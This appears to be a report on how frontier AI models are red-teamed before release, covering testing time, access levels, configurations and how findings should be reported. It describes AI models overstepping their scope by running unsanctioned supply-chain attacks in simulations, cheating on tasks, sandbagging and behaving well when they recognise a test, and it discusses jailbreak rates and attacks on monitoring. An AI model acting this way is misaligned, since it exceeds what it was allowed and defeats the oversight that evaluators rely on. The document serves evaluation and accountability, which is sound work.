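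Apollo's experience with Claude Sonnet 4.5 may explain why it needed new tests for scheming when it already had established ones. That model rarely deceived anyone in Apollo's tests, but Charnock and colleagues note Apollo's concern that it may have recognised that it was being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test. Repeating the same test can't resolve that doubt, so the evaluator has to design situations that the model doesn't recognise as tests and then check that they work. If Claude Opus 4.6 raised the same doubt, Apollo could not have resolved it by working faster.

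Apollo was right to decline. A hurried report would probably have contained few findings, and readers could have mistaken that for evidence that the model was safe. The published explanation also matters, because if Anthropic had only listed Apollo among the testers and given the date of the first checkpoint, readers might have assumed that a specialist in scheming had spent 12 days on the model and found nothing worth reporting.

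### The 20-business-day benchmark

The best-known benchmark for testing time is 20 business days, from the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. The chapter calls for giving both the developer's own evaluation teams and independent external ones enough time to "competently design and/or adapt, debug, execute, and analyse" an evaluation. How much is enough depends on the risk, the method and how new the method is, but the chapter gives "at least 20 business days" as an example that suits most risks and methods.

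AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, is more cautious. As quoted by miclchen, it describes at least 20 business days as "often necessary" for "substantially novel systems". Charnock and colleagues write at one point that the EU code requires 20 days for most evaluations, which overstates the code's text. A developer that allowed ten days for a familiar test of a modest update could argue that it had followed both AEF-1 and the code.

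The benchmark allows time for several stages of work. Evaluators must adapt their tests to the new model's tools and get the tests to run properly. A software fault or an unexpected refusal can make a model look less capable than it is, so the EU code also asks for engineering support to find and fix such problems. Some tests take a long time to run, and some need repeating. When a model fails a test, evaluators must work out whether it lacked the ability or the test was poor. Charnock and colleagues argue that evaluators with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious weaknesses, because they lack time to design new methods, build special software or rerun failed tests. More time can also prevent false alarms, since evaluators can try to reproduce a surprising result before they report it.

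Neither quoted figure includes the number of testers. At seven hours a day, 20 business days come to 140 hours for one tester and 700 for five. Charnock and colleagues assume constant staffing when they link longer windows to more expert hours. That assumption is reasonable for comparing two windows at the same organisation, but it doesn't hold across the table above. The EU code calls for adequate staffing, though a developer may rely on an external evaluator's word that it has enough people.

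### Shorter and continuous testing

Existing benchmarks and standard attacks can reveal a serious problem within days, and a quick check may be enough for a small update. Long tests take up the developer's staff time and can delay a release, which matters to a company under commercial pressure. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 73 days after Claude Opus 4.5, so a four-week external evaluation would have taken up more than a third of the interval.

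Charnock and colleagues also warn that the model may change so much during the 20 days that testers end up assessing a version nobody will use. This seems a better reason to repeat the most important tests on the final checkpoint than to shorten the whole evaluation, because the early work still gives testers time to build their tools and learn how the model behaves.

Continuous testing would reduce the conflict between thorough work and release dates, because evaluators who already know a company's systems don't have to start over with each model. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends that outside evaluators work inside companies continuously, so they can follow changes and check that fixes still work. Where that isn't yet feasible, it recommends periodic reviews of flexible length, with further reviews after serious incidents.

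The first two embedded assessments were much shorter. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. They had so much material that they left a substantial part of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. They also couldn't query the model involved, which more time alone would not have fixed.

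Under the European Commission's code, developers themselves run lighter evaluations throughout a model's life, at points set by factors such as elapsed time, training compute or a change in who can use the model. These don't have to meet the standards for a full evaluation, including the standard on time. Frequent automated checks help developers decide when to test more closely, but they are a poor substitute for that testing.

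### What 594 hours could find

Suppose Model M has a flaw that takes 200 person-hours to find on average, and every hour of testing is equally likely to reveal it. Each hour then has about a 1 in 200 chance of revealing the flaw. The chance of missing it for *h* hours is about e^(−h/200), so the chance of finding it within *h* hours is about 1 − e^(−h/200).

| Tester | Person-hours | Chance of finding the flaw |
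|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluator | 70 | 30% |
| Government institute | 224 | 67% |
| Contracted experts | 300 | 78% |
| All three | 594 | 95% |

On these assumptions, the evaluator would miss the flaw about seven times in ten, so a statement that it "found no serious problems" would be weak evidence that Model M had none. All the testers together would have a 95% chance of finding the flaw. If Model M had ten such flaws, and the testers' chance of finding each was independent of the others, they would have a 41% chance of missing at least one. If a single flaw took 2,000 hours to find on average, the testers would have only a 26% chance of finding it in 594 hours.

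Users also test a model after release, whether they mean to or not. A thousand people who each spent two hours trying to break Model M would put in 2,000 hours. If they searched as effectively as the testers, they would almost certainly find the 200-hour flaw.

The assumption that every hour is equally useful doesn't hold in real testing, and the simplest reason is that testers need time to prepare. If the evaluator's two researchers spent the first two of their five days getting their software to work, they would have only 42 of their 70 hours left to search, and their chance of finding the flaw would fall from 30% to 19%. With 20 days and the same two days of preparation, they would have 252 hours and a 72% chance. This is a strong argument for longer testing windows, because preparation can take up much of a short one.

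Testers may also share methods. If everyone testing Model M starts from the same published list of jailbreaks, the later hours largely repeat the earlier ones. Suppose there is an even chance that the shared method cannot find the flaw. The chance of finding it in 594 hours is then about 47%, and more hours could not raise it above 50%. A smaller team with a different approach would help more than another hundred people using the same list. Automated attempts are especially prone to this problem because a program can try thousands of variations on one idea.

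Testers also vary in skill. If the 30 contracted experts found flaws at a tenth of the other testers' rate, their 300 hours would be equivalent to only 30 of the other testers' hours, and the overall chance of finding the flaw would drop from 95% to 80%. Hours spent on one risk also do nothing to reveal a flaw in another. If the flaw were in biology and only the institute's biologists were looking there, their combined 112 hours would give them a 43% chance of finding it, even though the total for all testers would still be 594 hours.

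Finally, testers may lack the access or information to find a flaw, however long they look. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, notes METR's warning that its set-up for evaluating o3 was "not robust to sandbagging", meaning that the model could have underperformed on purpose. METR also warned that it had limited information about the model. An extra week of the same tests would not have removed either weakness.

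A developer shouldn't publish the output of this calculation as a measurement, because nobody knows the average time needed to find a flaw that hasn't been found. The calculation is still a way to think about a null result, since it shows how little a short search can rule out, even under generous assumptions.

### Which time figures to disclose

For each outside tester, the public record should give:

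- the dates of first access and the end of testing, separately for each checkpoint;
- the date on which the developer received the results, next to the date of the release decision;
- the number of working days on which testing took place;
- person-hours, divided between preparation, testing and analysis;
- person-hours for each risk area;
- automated attempts, with the number of distinct attack methods, and the compute used;
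- any planned test that the tester shortened or dropped for lack of time.

The tester should supply these figures or at least confirm them, because OpenAI and METR described the same work on o3 differently. Internal teams should record the same figures, although their testing hours may be harder to separate from ordinary development. If a developer will publish only two items, the most useful are the dates and the person-hours for each risk area. These show how long the testers had and which risks they examined, and are unlikely to help an attacker.

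Total hours measure effort more than skill. A developer could raise its total cheaply by hiring hundreds of novices, while one gifted attacker might break the model in an afternoon. A specialist who needed only 20 hours on average to find Model M's flaw would have a 97% chance of finding it in 70 hours, which is better than the whole group's chance in 594 hours. At seven hours a day, METR's employee at Anthropic would have worked about 105 hours in three weeks, and found vulnerabilities that the company's own staff had missed. Nobody should rank developers by their hours, and a regulator that set a minimum number would encourage developers to pad their totals.

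Readers need to know both how long testers searched and how skilled they were to interpret a search that found nothing. A successful attack proves that a flaw exists however long it took, but the time is still worth recording. A safeguard that a skilled tester defeats in ten minutes offers much less protection than one that withstands the same tester for 200 hours.

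## Which model was tested and what testers could do with it

Testing is evidence only about the version of the model the testers used. Developers often keep training a model while outsiders test it, and they can give two testers the same model with very different settings. The record therefore has to identify which version and settings each tester received and what the tester could do with the model.

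### A result belongs to one configuration

A configuration is the model together with everything around it that affects its answers. Five parts matter most:

- The checkpoint. Further training can add an ability, remove one or change what the model refuses.
- The system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's messages. As Charnock and colleagues point out, a model may fail to answer a dangerous question because its system prompt forbids it, even though it knows the answer.
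- The tools, and the software (often called a scaffold) that lets the model use them. A model that can run code may complete an attack that it could only describe in a chat.
- The reasoning effort, or how much working the model may write before it answers. A test at a low setting can underestimate what the model would do at a high one.
- The safeguards, and whether they were on or off.

In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) argues that evaluators need to test the model with and without safeguards, because safeguards can hide a dangerous ability that still matters if someone later bypasses them.

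### When the released model is not the tested one

Outside testers often start before training has finished. METR had only an earlier checkpoint of GPT-4.5. In the company survey in Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), OpenAI says it gave the outside testers of GPT-5.5 early checkpoints and then the final launch candidates. Testers who have both can repeat their most important tests on the launch candidates.

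The survey also asked whether each company had released the same version that went through its final round of safety evaluations. Anthropic, Meta and Z.ai, a Chinese developer, answered yes. Google DeepMind answered that it had modified the model further and described all the changes in its documentation, but then explained that the model card for Gemini 3.1 Pro omitted some "very minor fine-tuning changes", although its fuller reports on other models give more detail. The changes may well have been minor, but readers of the model card couldn't judge that without knowing about them.

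A version identifier would show whether two tests used the same model. The developer can create one by computing a hash, a short string of characters, from the file that holds the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). If two hashes match, the weights are almost certainly identical. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so a mismatch shows that something changed but not how much. The hash doesn't cover the system prompt or the filters, which need their own version numbers.

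A red-teaming record should list each change made to the model after testing, with its date, its purpose and any tests the developer repeated afterwards. If a developer trained a model to refuse fewer harmless requests after outsiders had tested its refusals, those tests would need repeating, but an earlier finding about the model's knowledge of chemistry would probably still hold.

### Kinds of access

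The most basic access lets testers send prompts and read the answers. They can find many jailbreaks this way, but they can't try every prompt. Charnock and colleagues note that such testing has proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only a particular input triggers.

With visible reasoning, testers can read the text that the model writes while working on a problem. This can help them distinguish a refusal or a weak attempt from a lack of ability.

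A "helpful-only" version of a model has not been trained to refuse harmful requests. A model that has had this training can still refuse when its filters are switched off. In the Future of Life Institute survey, OpenAI and Meta reported giving at least one evaluator a helpful-only version. The most that Google DeepMind reported for Gemini 3.1 Pro was switching off the filters relevant to each tester's subject. A tester whose request Gemini refused might not have known whether the model was capable of helping.

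Testers with fine-tuning access can train the model further on their own examples, which can remove refusals and draw out abilities that prompts miss. This matters most when users will also be able to fine-tune the model. If they won't, the result is better read as an upper limit on the danger than as a description of what the public could do.

Access to a model's internals means access to its weights or its activations (the values inside the network as it processes a prompt). Evaluators can search these for signs of hidden abilities or deception, and alter them to see how the model's behaviour changes. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no outside evaluator had yet tested a closed model with full access of this kind. Such access carries the greatest risk of theft, although evaluators can work through an interface that keeps the weights on the developer's servers.

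Access to documents and internal test results is separate from access to the model itself. This material can cover the training data, the release settings, the safeguards and the developer's own evaluations. What the developer shares ranges from a one-line assurance to full transcripts. OpenAI once assured METR that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Such an assurance is helpful, but the evaluator has to take it on trust.

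For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave AISI much more: prototype safeguards, the design of the monitoring system, the policy on biological content and the reasoning of the monitoring models. An attacker would have none of this, so a successful break by AISI would not show that an ordinary attacker could do the same. If AISI had failed even with this help, that would have been strong evidence that the safeguards were effective.

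### Rate limits and logging

Usage limits can restrict testing even when testers have the right kind of access. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta told the Future of Life Institute that evaluators had higher limits than the public but still faced caps. None of their published answers includes figures for these limits.

The number of queries testers can send affects their chance of finding rare behaviour. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a certain prompt once in 1,000 tries. A tester who sends the prompt 1,000 times has a 37% chance of never seeing that answer (0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37). Sending it 3,000 times reduces the chance to 5%, but under a cap of 500 queries a day, testing that one prompt would take six days.

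Log-probabilities, which measure how likely the model is to produce each possible next piece of text, can sometimes shorten the work. If the dangerous answer is short and the tester knows its exact wording, the tester can calculate its probability without waiting for the model to produce it. This works less well when the same dangerous advice could be worded in thousands of ways.

Testers also need to know whether the developer can see their tests. OpenAI says it can avoid keeping evaluators' prompts and answers, on request and where technically feasible, and Google DeepMind says it doesn't log them. A draft EU regulation of March 2026 would let the European Commission order a developer to switch off logging during the Commission's own evaluations. Uuk supports this power because a developer that could see the tests might adapt the model to them.

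### Three levels of access

The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't define the term precisely. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels (AL1 to AL3) and match each to a standard in the code. They also discuss how access affects missed dangers and false alarms.

| Level | What evaluators receive | Missed dangers | False alarms | Standard in the EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
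| AL1 | Queries, visible reasoning, checkpoints, helpful-only versions and basic information | Evaluators find mainly obvious problems | Limited context makes a surprising result hard to explain | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | AL1 plus fine-tuning, log-probabilities, filter responses and details of internal test methods | Fine-tuning can expose abilities that prompts miss | More precise measurements reduce errors due to chance | "State of the art" |
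| AL3 | AL2 plus model internals, full internal reports and transcripts | Evaluators can look for hidden abilities directly | Evaluators can trace a surprising result to its cause | "More innovative" |

They suggest AL1 for small updates or low-risk models, AL2 for significant jumps in ability, and AL3 for the largest jumps or when the release decision depends on the results. They think developers could offer AL2 now because existing technical and legal protections can deal with most of the security risk.

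The match with the code is Charnock and colleagues' own reading, and parts of it depend on inference. For example, for monitoring after release, the code asks developers to give outsiders the versions with the fewest safeguards, along with visible reasoning. Charnock and colleagues infer that evaluators should get the same access before release because the cost and risk would be similar. This inference is reasonable, but a developer could dispute it. They also warn that meeting "best practice" may not be enough to comply with the code.

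AL1 is described as black-box access with "minimal information", but it also requires details of how the filters work and at least 20 business days of testing. Google DeepMind's access for Gemini 3.1 Pro appears to fall short of AL1 because no evaluator received a helpful-only version. The two companies that answered the Future of Life Institute's question about testing time both said their longest period was between two and three weeks, which is also too short for AL1.

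A record should list each kind of access separately, because a single overall access level can hide gaps. More of one kind doesn't always make up for less of another. For example, a complete description of the training data may not help an evaluator find a backdoor if they can only prompt the model.

### Why a clean result may mislead

Deeper access is especially valuable when testers find nothing wrong, because a dangerous model can look safe in tests. It may recognise a test and behave better than usual (evaluation awareness), as Apollo suspected of Claude Sonnet 4.5, or deliberately perform badly on a test of a dangerous ability (sandbagging). Neither problem casts much doubt on a positive result, because a model that completes a dangerous task has shown that it can.

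METR warned that its evaluation of o3 could miss deliberate underperformance. Uuk concludes that METR could not have detected it without access to o3's internal reasoning. The warning doesn't mean that o3 underperformed, but it makes a low score weaker evidence that o3 lacked an ability.

METR had more information when it evaluated GPT-5. According to its *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), an AI review of GPT-5's reasoning helped METR judge that the model was unlikely to be underperforming strategically. The review also detected many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to an "assurance checklist" also made METR more confident that the measurements were not misleading.

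A model's reasoning is a useful check only if it reflects how the model reached its answer, and a checklist depends on the developer's honesty. METR expected that extending the approach to more capable models would take considerable work. Testers can also look for sandbagging by fine-tuning the model or examining its internals, but neither method can rule it out.

### What testers are told to look for

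The testers' instructions also affect the result. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* reviews 228 red-teaming exercises and methods, 38 that relied on people and 190 that were automated. The instructions ranged from a single line to several hundred words, and differed in how precisely they named a risk and whether they gave examples or defined harm.

The researchers then ran an experiment with five real sets of instructions, from Anthropic, Meta, AISI, the South Korean university KAIST and the security company Gray Swan. They had an AI model rewrite each set for three kinds of harm (physical, psychological and harm to people's autonomy) at three levels of detail. For physical harm, the most general version named only the category, the next named loss of life, and the most specific asked for instructions for making the poison ricin.

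This produced 45 sets of instructions. One AI model wrote 100 attacks from each set and refined them with a standard method. The researchers tried the attacks on five models with publicly available weights, for 22,500 attempts in total. Another AI model judged the 20,812 usable results.

| Feature of the instructions | Share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Examples of harm | 21.7% with, 14.4% without |
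| Definitions of harm | 15.1% with, 18.7% without |
| Length | 18.0% short, 14.9% medium, 19.2% long |
| Detail about the risk | 18.3% low, 16.1% medium, 17.3% high |

These averages combine models with very different results. Against GLM-5.2, the largest of the five, attacks succeeded 13.9% of the time when based on the general instructions about physical harm and 5.3% when based on the most specific ones. The researchers attribute the difference to explicit mentions of severe harm triggering the model's refusals.

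The study bases its claim that instructions matter nearly as much as the choice of target model on a statistical analysis. A typical change in the target model multiplies the odds of a successful attack by an estimated 1.31, compared with 1.24 for the kind of harm and 1.16 for the set of instructions. If the success rate started at 17%, those changes would raise it to about 21%, 20% and 19% respectively.

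The claim therefore holds if "instructions" includes the harm that testers are looking for, but the study doesn't establish it for wording alone. The figure of 1.16 excludes the effects of examples and definitions, and the gap between instructions with and without examples is large. But the researchers can't separate the effect of examples from the sets' other differences, because there were only five original sets and each either had examples or didn't. All the factors in the analysis, including the target model, explained only about 10% of the variation in results.

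The experiment also used AI attackers, although the original instructions were written for people, who might respond to them differently. The researchers compressed some of the target models to save computing power, which may have weakened the models' refusals. A different AI judge might also have given different success rates. But the researchers found the same main patterns with a proprietary frontier model, first as the attacker and then as the target.

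Even with these limits, the study is a good reason to publish testers' instructions. If the exact text would help attackers, the developer can disclose which harms the instructions named, how specifically, and whether they included examples or definitions.

### Which of Model M's results can be combined

The government institute tested an early checkpoint of Model M, called M-1, with the filters off. M-1 could still refuse requests because of its training. Three weeks later, the independent evaluator tested a newer checkpoint, M-2, with the filters on.

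Suppose M-1 gave useful help with 40% of the institute's dangerous tasks, and M-2 answered 10% of the evaluator's dangerous requests despite its safeguards. The developer would be wrong to multiply the two figures and conclude that only 4% of dangerous requests would succeed, because the testers used different tasks and checkpoints.

The calculation would be unreliable even if the tasks and checkpoints had been the same. Multiplying gives the right answer only if the safeguards are equally likely to stop useful and useless answers. The success rate could be 10% if the model could help with every request that got through, or zero if it answered all of them badly.

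Other results can be carried forward with more or less confidence:

| Result | What it indicates about the released model |
|---|---|
| M-1 could plan a dangerous experiment | The released model probably can too, unless later training removed the ability |
| M-1 could not write a working cyberattack | Little, because later training may have added the ability |
| A jailbreak got past M-2's safeguards | It will probably still work if the model and safeguards have not changed |
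| M-2 gave no help with a cyberattack | Little about its ability, because the safeguards may have hidden it |

Together, the two positive results mean that a user might be able to get help with the dangerous experiment if the jailbreak also works for biology. To test this, the evaluator could use the jailbreak to give M-2 the institute's task, and the institute's biologists could grade the answer. The two negative results, even together, don't show that Model M is safe from misuse in cyberattacks, because nobody tested the newer checkpoint's ability without filters.

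The testing hours can't simply be added together either. If a flaw first appeared in M-2, the institute could not have found it in its 224 hours. At most 370 of the 594 hours could then count toward finding the flaw, and only if all the contracted experts used M-2. For a flaw that takes 200 hours to find on average, going from 594 hours to 370 lowers the chance of finding it from 95% to 84%.

A small repeat test would solve much of this problem. The institute could run 20 of its tasks on the release candidate, first with the filters off and then on. The results would show whether the model's ability had changed and how much the filters reduced it.

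### Access entries for the record

For each tester and each checkpoint, the record should state:

- the version identifier and date, alongside those of the released model;
- the system prompt, tools, scaffold and reasoning effort;
- which safeguards were on, with trained refusals, filters and account monitoring listed separately;
- every change after testing, and which tests the developer repeated;
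- which kinds of model access the tester had;
- which documents and internal results the tester saw, and whether in full, in summary or only as an assurance;
- the rate limits, whether the tester reached them and whether the developer logged the tests;
- the instructions, or a description of them;
- any access that the tester asked for and did not get, with the reason and the effect on the testing.

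The tester should confirm the last entry, since a developer may not see what a refusal prevented. Security is a legitimate reason to refuse, but the developer should explain why safer arrangements, such as running the test on its own servers, would not have been enough. A shortage of staff or time is a different kind of reason, and the developer should state it plainly instead of calling it security. Model M's entry might read:

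| Request | Developer's reason for refusing | Effect on the testing |
|---|---|---|
| The institute asked to fine-tune M-1 | No engineer was free to supervise the work | Nobody checked whether fine-tuning would reveal further abilities |
| The evaluator asked to see M-2's reasoning | Competitors could use the reasoning to copy the model | The evaluator could not look for signs of sandbagging |
| The evaluator asked for M-2 without filters | The release date was too close | Nobody measured the newer checkpoint's abilities without filters |

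## How findings should be reported

A finding should include enough detail for the people approving a release to judge how serious the problem is, and for other testers to check it. "The evaluator found a jailbreak in Model M" is too vague for either purpose. The jailbreak might have worked every time or once in a thousand attempts, and it might have produced instructions for making a poison or only mildly offensive text.

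### The parts of a finding

Besides identifying the model's version and settings, each finding should contain:

- The threat tested, meaning who might do harm, how, and which of the model's abilities would help them. "Biological risk" is too broad, because a novice and a trained virologist need different kinds of help.
- The method, in general terms. Readers should learn whether people or programs made the attempts, whether they adapted after a refusal, and who or what judged the answers.
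- The number of attempts and successes, with a definition of each. One attempt could be a single prompt or an hour-long conversation.
- The uncertainty. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. On similar questions its score could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 89%, so a rival that scored 87 may be no better.
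- The severity, which is how much harm a success could do. The tester and the developer may rate this differently, so the entry should name whoever chose the rating.
- Reproducibility, meaning how often the same attack works when the tester repeats it, and whether anyone else has made it work.
- A comparison with earlier models on the same test, with the same settings.
- The tester's own conclusion and how confident the tester is in it. SecureBio, for example, called GPT-5.5's performance on its tests of longer tasks "strong albeit less conclusive" than its results on knowledge questions.

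A finding can be important even if nobody can estimate how often the behaviour occurs. AISI made this point about an agent that took real-world actions during one of its evaluations. AISI had seen only a few such events, under very specific conditions, and could not tell how likely they were elsewhere, but it could confirm that the behaviour was "possible, sustained, and new". An entry for such a finding can describe the events and leave the rate blank.

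### GPT-6 Astra in AISI's simulation

On 28 September 2026 AISI published results showing that GPT-6 Astra had carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which target software that other people's systems rely on. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra carried one through to the end in 29.2% of its runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its own, and GPT-5.5 never did.

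In these pre-release tests, AISI switched off the classifiers that normally block this kind of activity. The tests ran in a simulation, so no live system was at risk. When AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to certain local parts of the environment, Astra still occasionally completed an attack outside them. The model often requested permission first, and an automated reply told it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval.

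The 29.2% is therefore the rate for an unfiltered model in AISI's scenarios. It does not measure how likely an ordinary customer's session is to end in an attack, or how well OpenAI's classifiers would have worked. AISI's main reservation was that Astra may have behaved differently because it detected signs of a simulation. After reviewing the transcripts and earlier incidents, AISI concluded only that the model might attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

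Help Net Security gives percentages without the number of runs. If AISI ran each model equally often, the smallest number of runs per model that would produce both percentages is 48, with 14 completed attacks by Astra and three by Sol. If there were 48 runs per model and they were independent, the 95% confidence intervals are about 18% to 43% for Astra and 2% to 17% for Sol. Chance would then be an unlikely explanation for Astra's higher rate, but it could easily explain the difference between Sol's three attacks and GPT-5.5's none. Readers shouldn't have to reconstruct the counts, and publishing them would take one line.

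OpenAI viewed the same model more favourably, describing Astra in its safety overview as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorized scope. The evidence in OpenAI's system card includes a simulation of more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol.

Both sets of results could be correct, because a model may misbehave less often in everyday coding and more often in a security exercise where an attack would help it reach its goal. But the coding tasks alone don't support the general conclusion that the model "stays within its authorized scope". Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* points out that OpenAI described the independent findings in its system card but left them out of its launch announcement,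 so anyone who read only the announcement would have missed the disagreement. The record should present the two results together and state which situations each party tested.

### How scoring choices change a result

METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In June 2026 it gave three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, ranging from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated.

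Counting a cheated run as a failure lowers the estimate, and counting it as a success raises it. Neither choice is clearly right, because cheating doesn't show whether the model could have done the task honestly. METR was right to publish all three figures. The largest is about 24 times the smallest, so a developer that quoted only one would be hiding how much the result depended on the scoring rule.

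A test's format can also hide a difference between models. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) describes a virology test on which OpenAI reported scores of 59% for both o3 and the older o1. OpenAI had used a version with one correct choice per question. SecureBio, which created the test, later gave both models its recommended version, which required them to select every correct choice. o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier version may have been unable to measure the improvement. A comparison with an earlier model should therefore mention any change to the standard test and whether the test can still measure improvement.

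### What a clean result can rule out

Suppose the independent evaluator makes 600 attempts to get M-2's help with a cyberattack, and none succeeds. If each attempt has the same chance *p* of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the chance of 600 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^600. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which such a run of failures would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)^600 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/600) ≈ 0.005

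If all 600 attempts fail, the upper bound on the success rate is about 0.5%, or one success in 200 attempts. (Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer.) The true rate may be much lower, or zero.

At that rate, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.995^1000, or about 99%. An attacker with a script could easily make 1,000 attempts if the developer didn't notice and close the account. To be 95% confident that the chance of any success in 1,000 attempts is below 5%, the evaluator would need to make about 58,000 attempts without a success.

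Even the 0.5% bound can be too low. The evaluator might have made the 600 attempts by trying 20 techniques with 30 wordings each. If all the wordings of a technique succeed or fail together, the evaluator has made only 20 independent attempts, and the upper bound rises to about 14%. If an automated judge misses half of all successes, the bound for 600 independent attempts doubles to about 1%. The bound also applies only to attempts like the ones the evaluator made, not to techniques that nobody tried.

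"No successful attacks" is an incomplete finding. "No successes in 600 attempts, with 20 techniques, 30 wordings of each, and a person judging every answer" is only slightly longer and lets readers work out what the test could have missed.

### Why single and repeated attempts can't be compared

ISED distinguishes tests in which someone asks a model a question once from tests in which they ask it in hundreds of ways, as people do when looking for a jailbreak. Results from the two kinds of test can't be compared directly.

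Attack success rates measured over different numbers of attempts can't be compared directly. Suppose one developer reports that attackers get a harmful answer on 5% of single attempts, and a rival reports that they succeed on 40% of requests when they can try each request 100 times. If every attempt has the same independent chance of succeeding, the rival's rate is only about 0.5% per attempt. Its model is then about ten times harder to break on any one attempt, even though its reported rate is eight times higher. Within 100 attempts, the first developer's model would give a harmful answer to more than 99% of requests.

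This conversion is unreliable because some requests are easier to get through than others. The 5% figure could also mean that one request in 20 always succeeds and the others never do, in which case 100 attempts at each request would still succeed on only 5% of them. With a single-attempt rate of 5%, the rate after 100 attempts could therefore be anywhere from 5% to over 99%. Testers have to measure the repeated rate, and it's best to report success after 1, 10 and 100 attempts on the same set of requests. They should also disclose whether the attacker could change the wording between attempts.

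### Null results and unfinished tests

Testers should report failed attacks and unchanged scores as carefully as successes. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* does this well. Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and exploiting flaws (average success on one set of challenges rose from 85% to 100%), but hardly better at evading detection (52%, compared with 51%). Irregular also found that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets".

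But both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took over a hardened company network in AISI's hardest simulated cyberattack, whose results came out on 1 December 2026. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because "hardened" can describe very different defences. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI's network had automated protection on its machines but no security team watching for intruders. AISI had also turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it didn't work well in the simulation. Reports of a null result should list the defences that stopped the model, so readers can tell whether a later success overturns it.

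The same test shows how to report problems with the testing. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault ended its twelfth, as Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. AISI also disclosed a set-up error that gave the models more access at the start than it had intended. These disclosures let readers discount the results as much as they think necessary. By the same 95% standard as before, even 12 successes in 12 runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 78%.

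Reports should also state whether a time is for the fastest run or the median. The Jakarta Post's figure of just over five hours for GPT-6.2 Astra was probably for its fastest run, because Help Net Security gives a median of 15.4 hours. A company planning its defences might care about either figure, but it needs to know which one it is reading.

For an abandoned test, the entry should describe what the tester planned, how far the work got, why it stopped and what question remains open. The record should therefore include Apollo's decision to give no formal assessment of Claude Opus 4.6 as a finding. It should also list any risk that nobody tested, because readers can easily assume that the model passed if the system card doesn't mention the risk. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) notes that the evaluations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 prioritised biological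 risks and included none for chemical risks.

### STREAM, a standard for chemical and biological tests

The most detailed published checklist for reporting dangerous-capability tests is STREAM, which McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, developed after consulting 23 experts from government, AI companies, universities and civil society. It covers benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks, on chemistry and biology. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups:

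| Group | Number of criteria | What the developer should report |
|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | 3 | The threat and the ability measured; which scores would show that a dangerous ability is present or absent; a sample question and answer |
| Test construction and grading | 9 | The number of questions; the answer format and scoring; how experts wrote and checked the answer key. For human graders: who they were, how they graded and how far they agreed. For an AI grader: which model it was, how it graded and whether anyone checked its grades |
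| Elicitation, or getting the model to show all it can do | 3 | The exact version; the active safeguards and any attempts to bypass them; the prompts, tools and computing limits |
| Model performance | 3 | Typical and highest scores; the uncertainty and number of runs; results under other conditions |
| Baseline performance | 5 | If people took the test: who they were, how they scored and under what conditions. If nobody did: why not, and what else readers can compare the score with |
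| Interpretation | 5 | The conclusion about risk and the evidence for it; what results would have changed it; a forecast for the near future; how long staff had to consider the results before release; any notable disagreements |

A developer can score half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum requirement and a full point for meeting the whole criterion. For model versions, the minimum is to state which versions the testers used and whether any matched the released one. If they used only earlier versions, full credit also requires an estimate of how the released model's abilities differ. Model M's developer could easily earn the half point but would have to do more work to earn the full point.

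STREAM measures only how well a developer describes its tests. A developer could get a full score by fully describing a poor test of a dangerous model. The standard also leaves out red teaming, for which McCaslin and colleagues expect many of the criteria to be useful but not sufficient. A version for red teaming would also have to cover how many distinct techniques testers used, how they adapted them and when they stopped testing.

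The criterion most worth borrowing is that a report should state what results would have changed the developer's conclusion, and whether the developer told anyone before the test. Without such a commitment, a developer can look at a worrying score and decide that the threshold should have been higher. Model M's developer could have told the government institute in advance that it would delay the release if the safeguards let through more than 5% of dangerous requests. The evaluator's finding of 10% would then have met an agreed condition for delay. A developer may still have good reasons to change its mind after seeing the evidence, but it would have to explain them.

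### What published reports leave out

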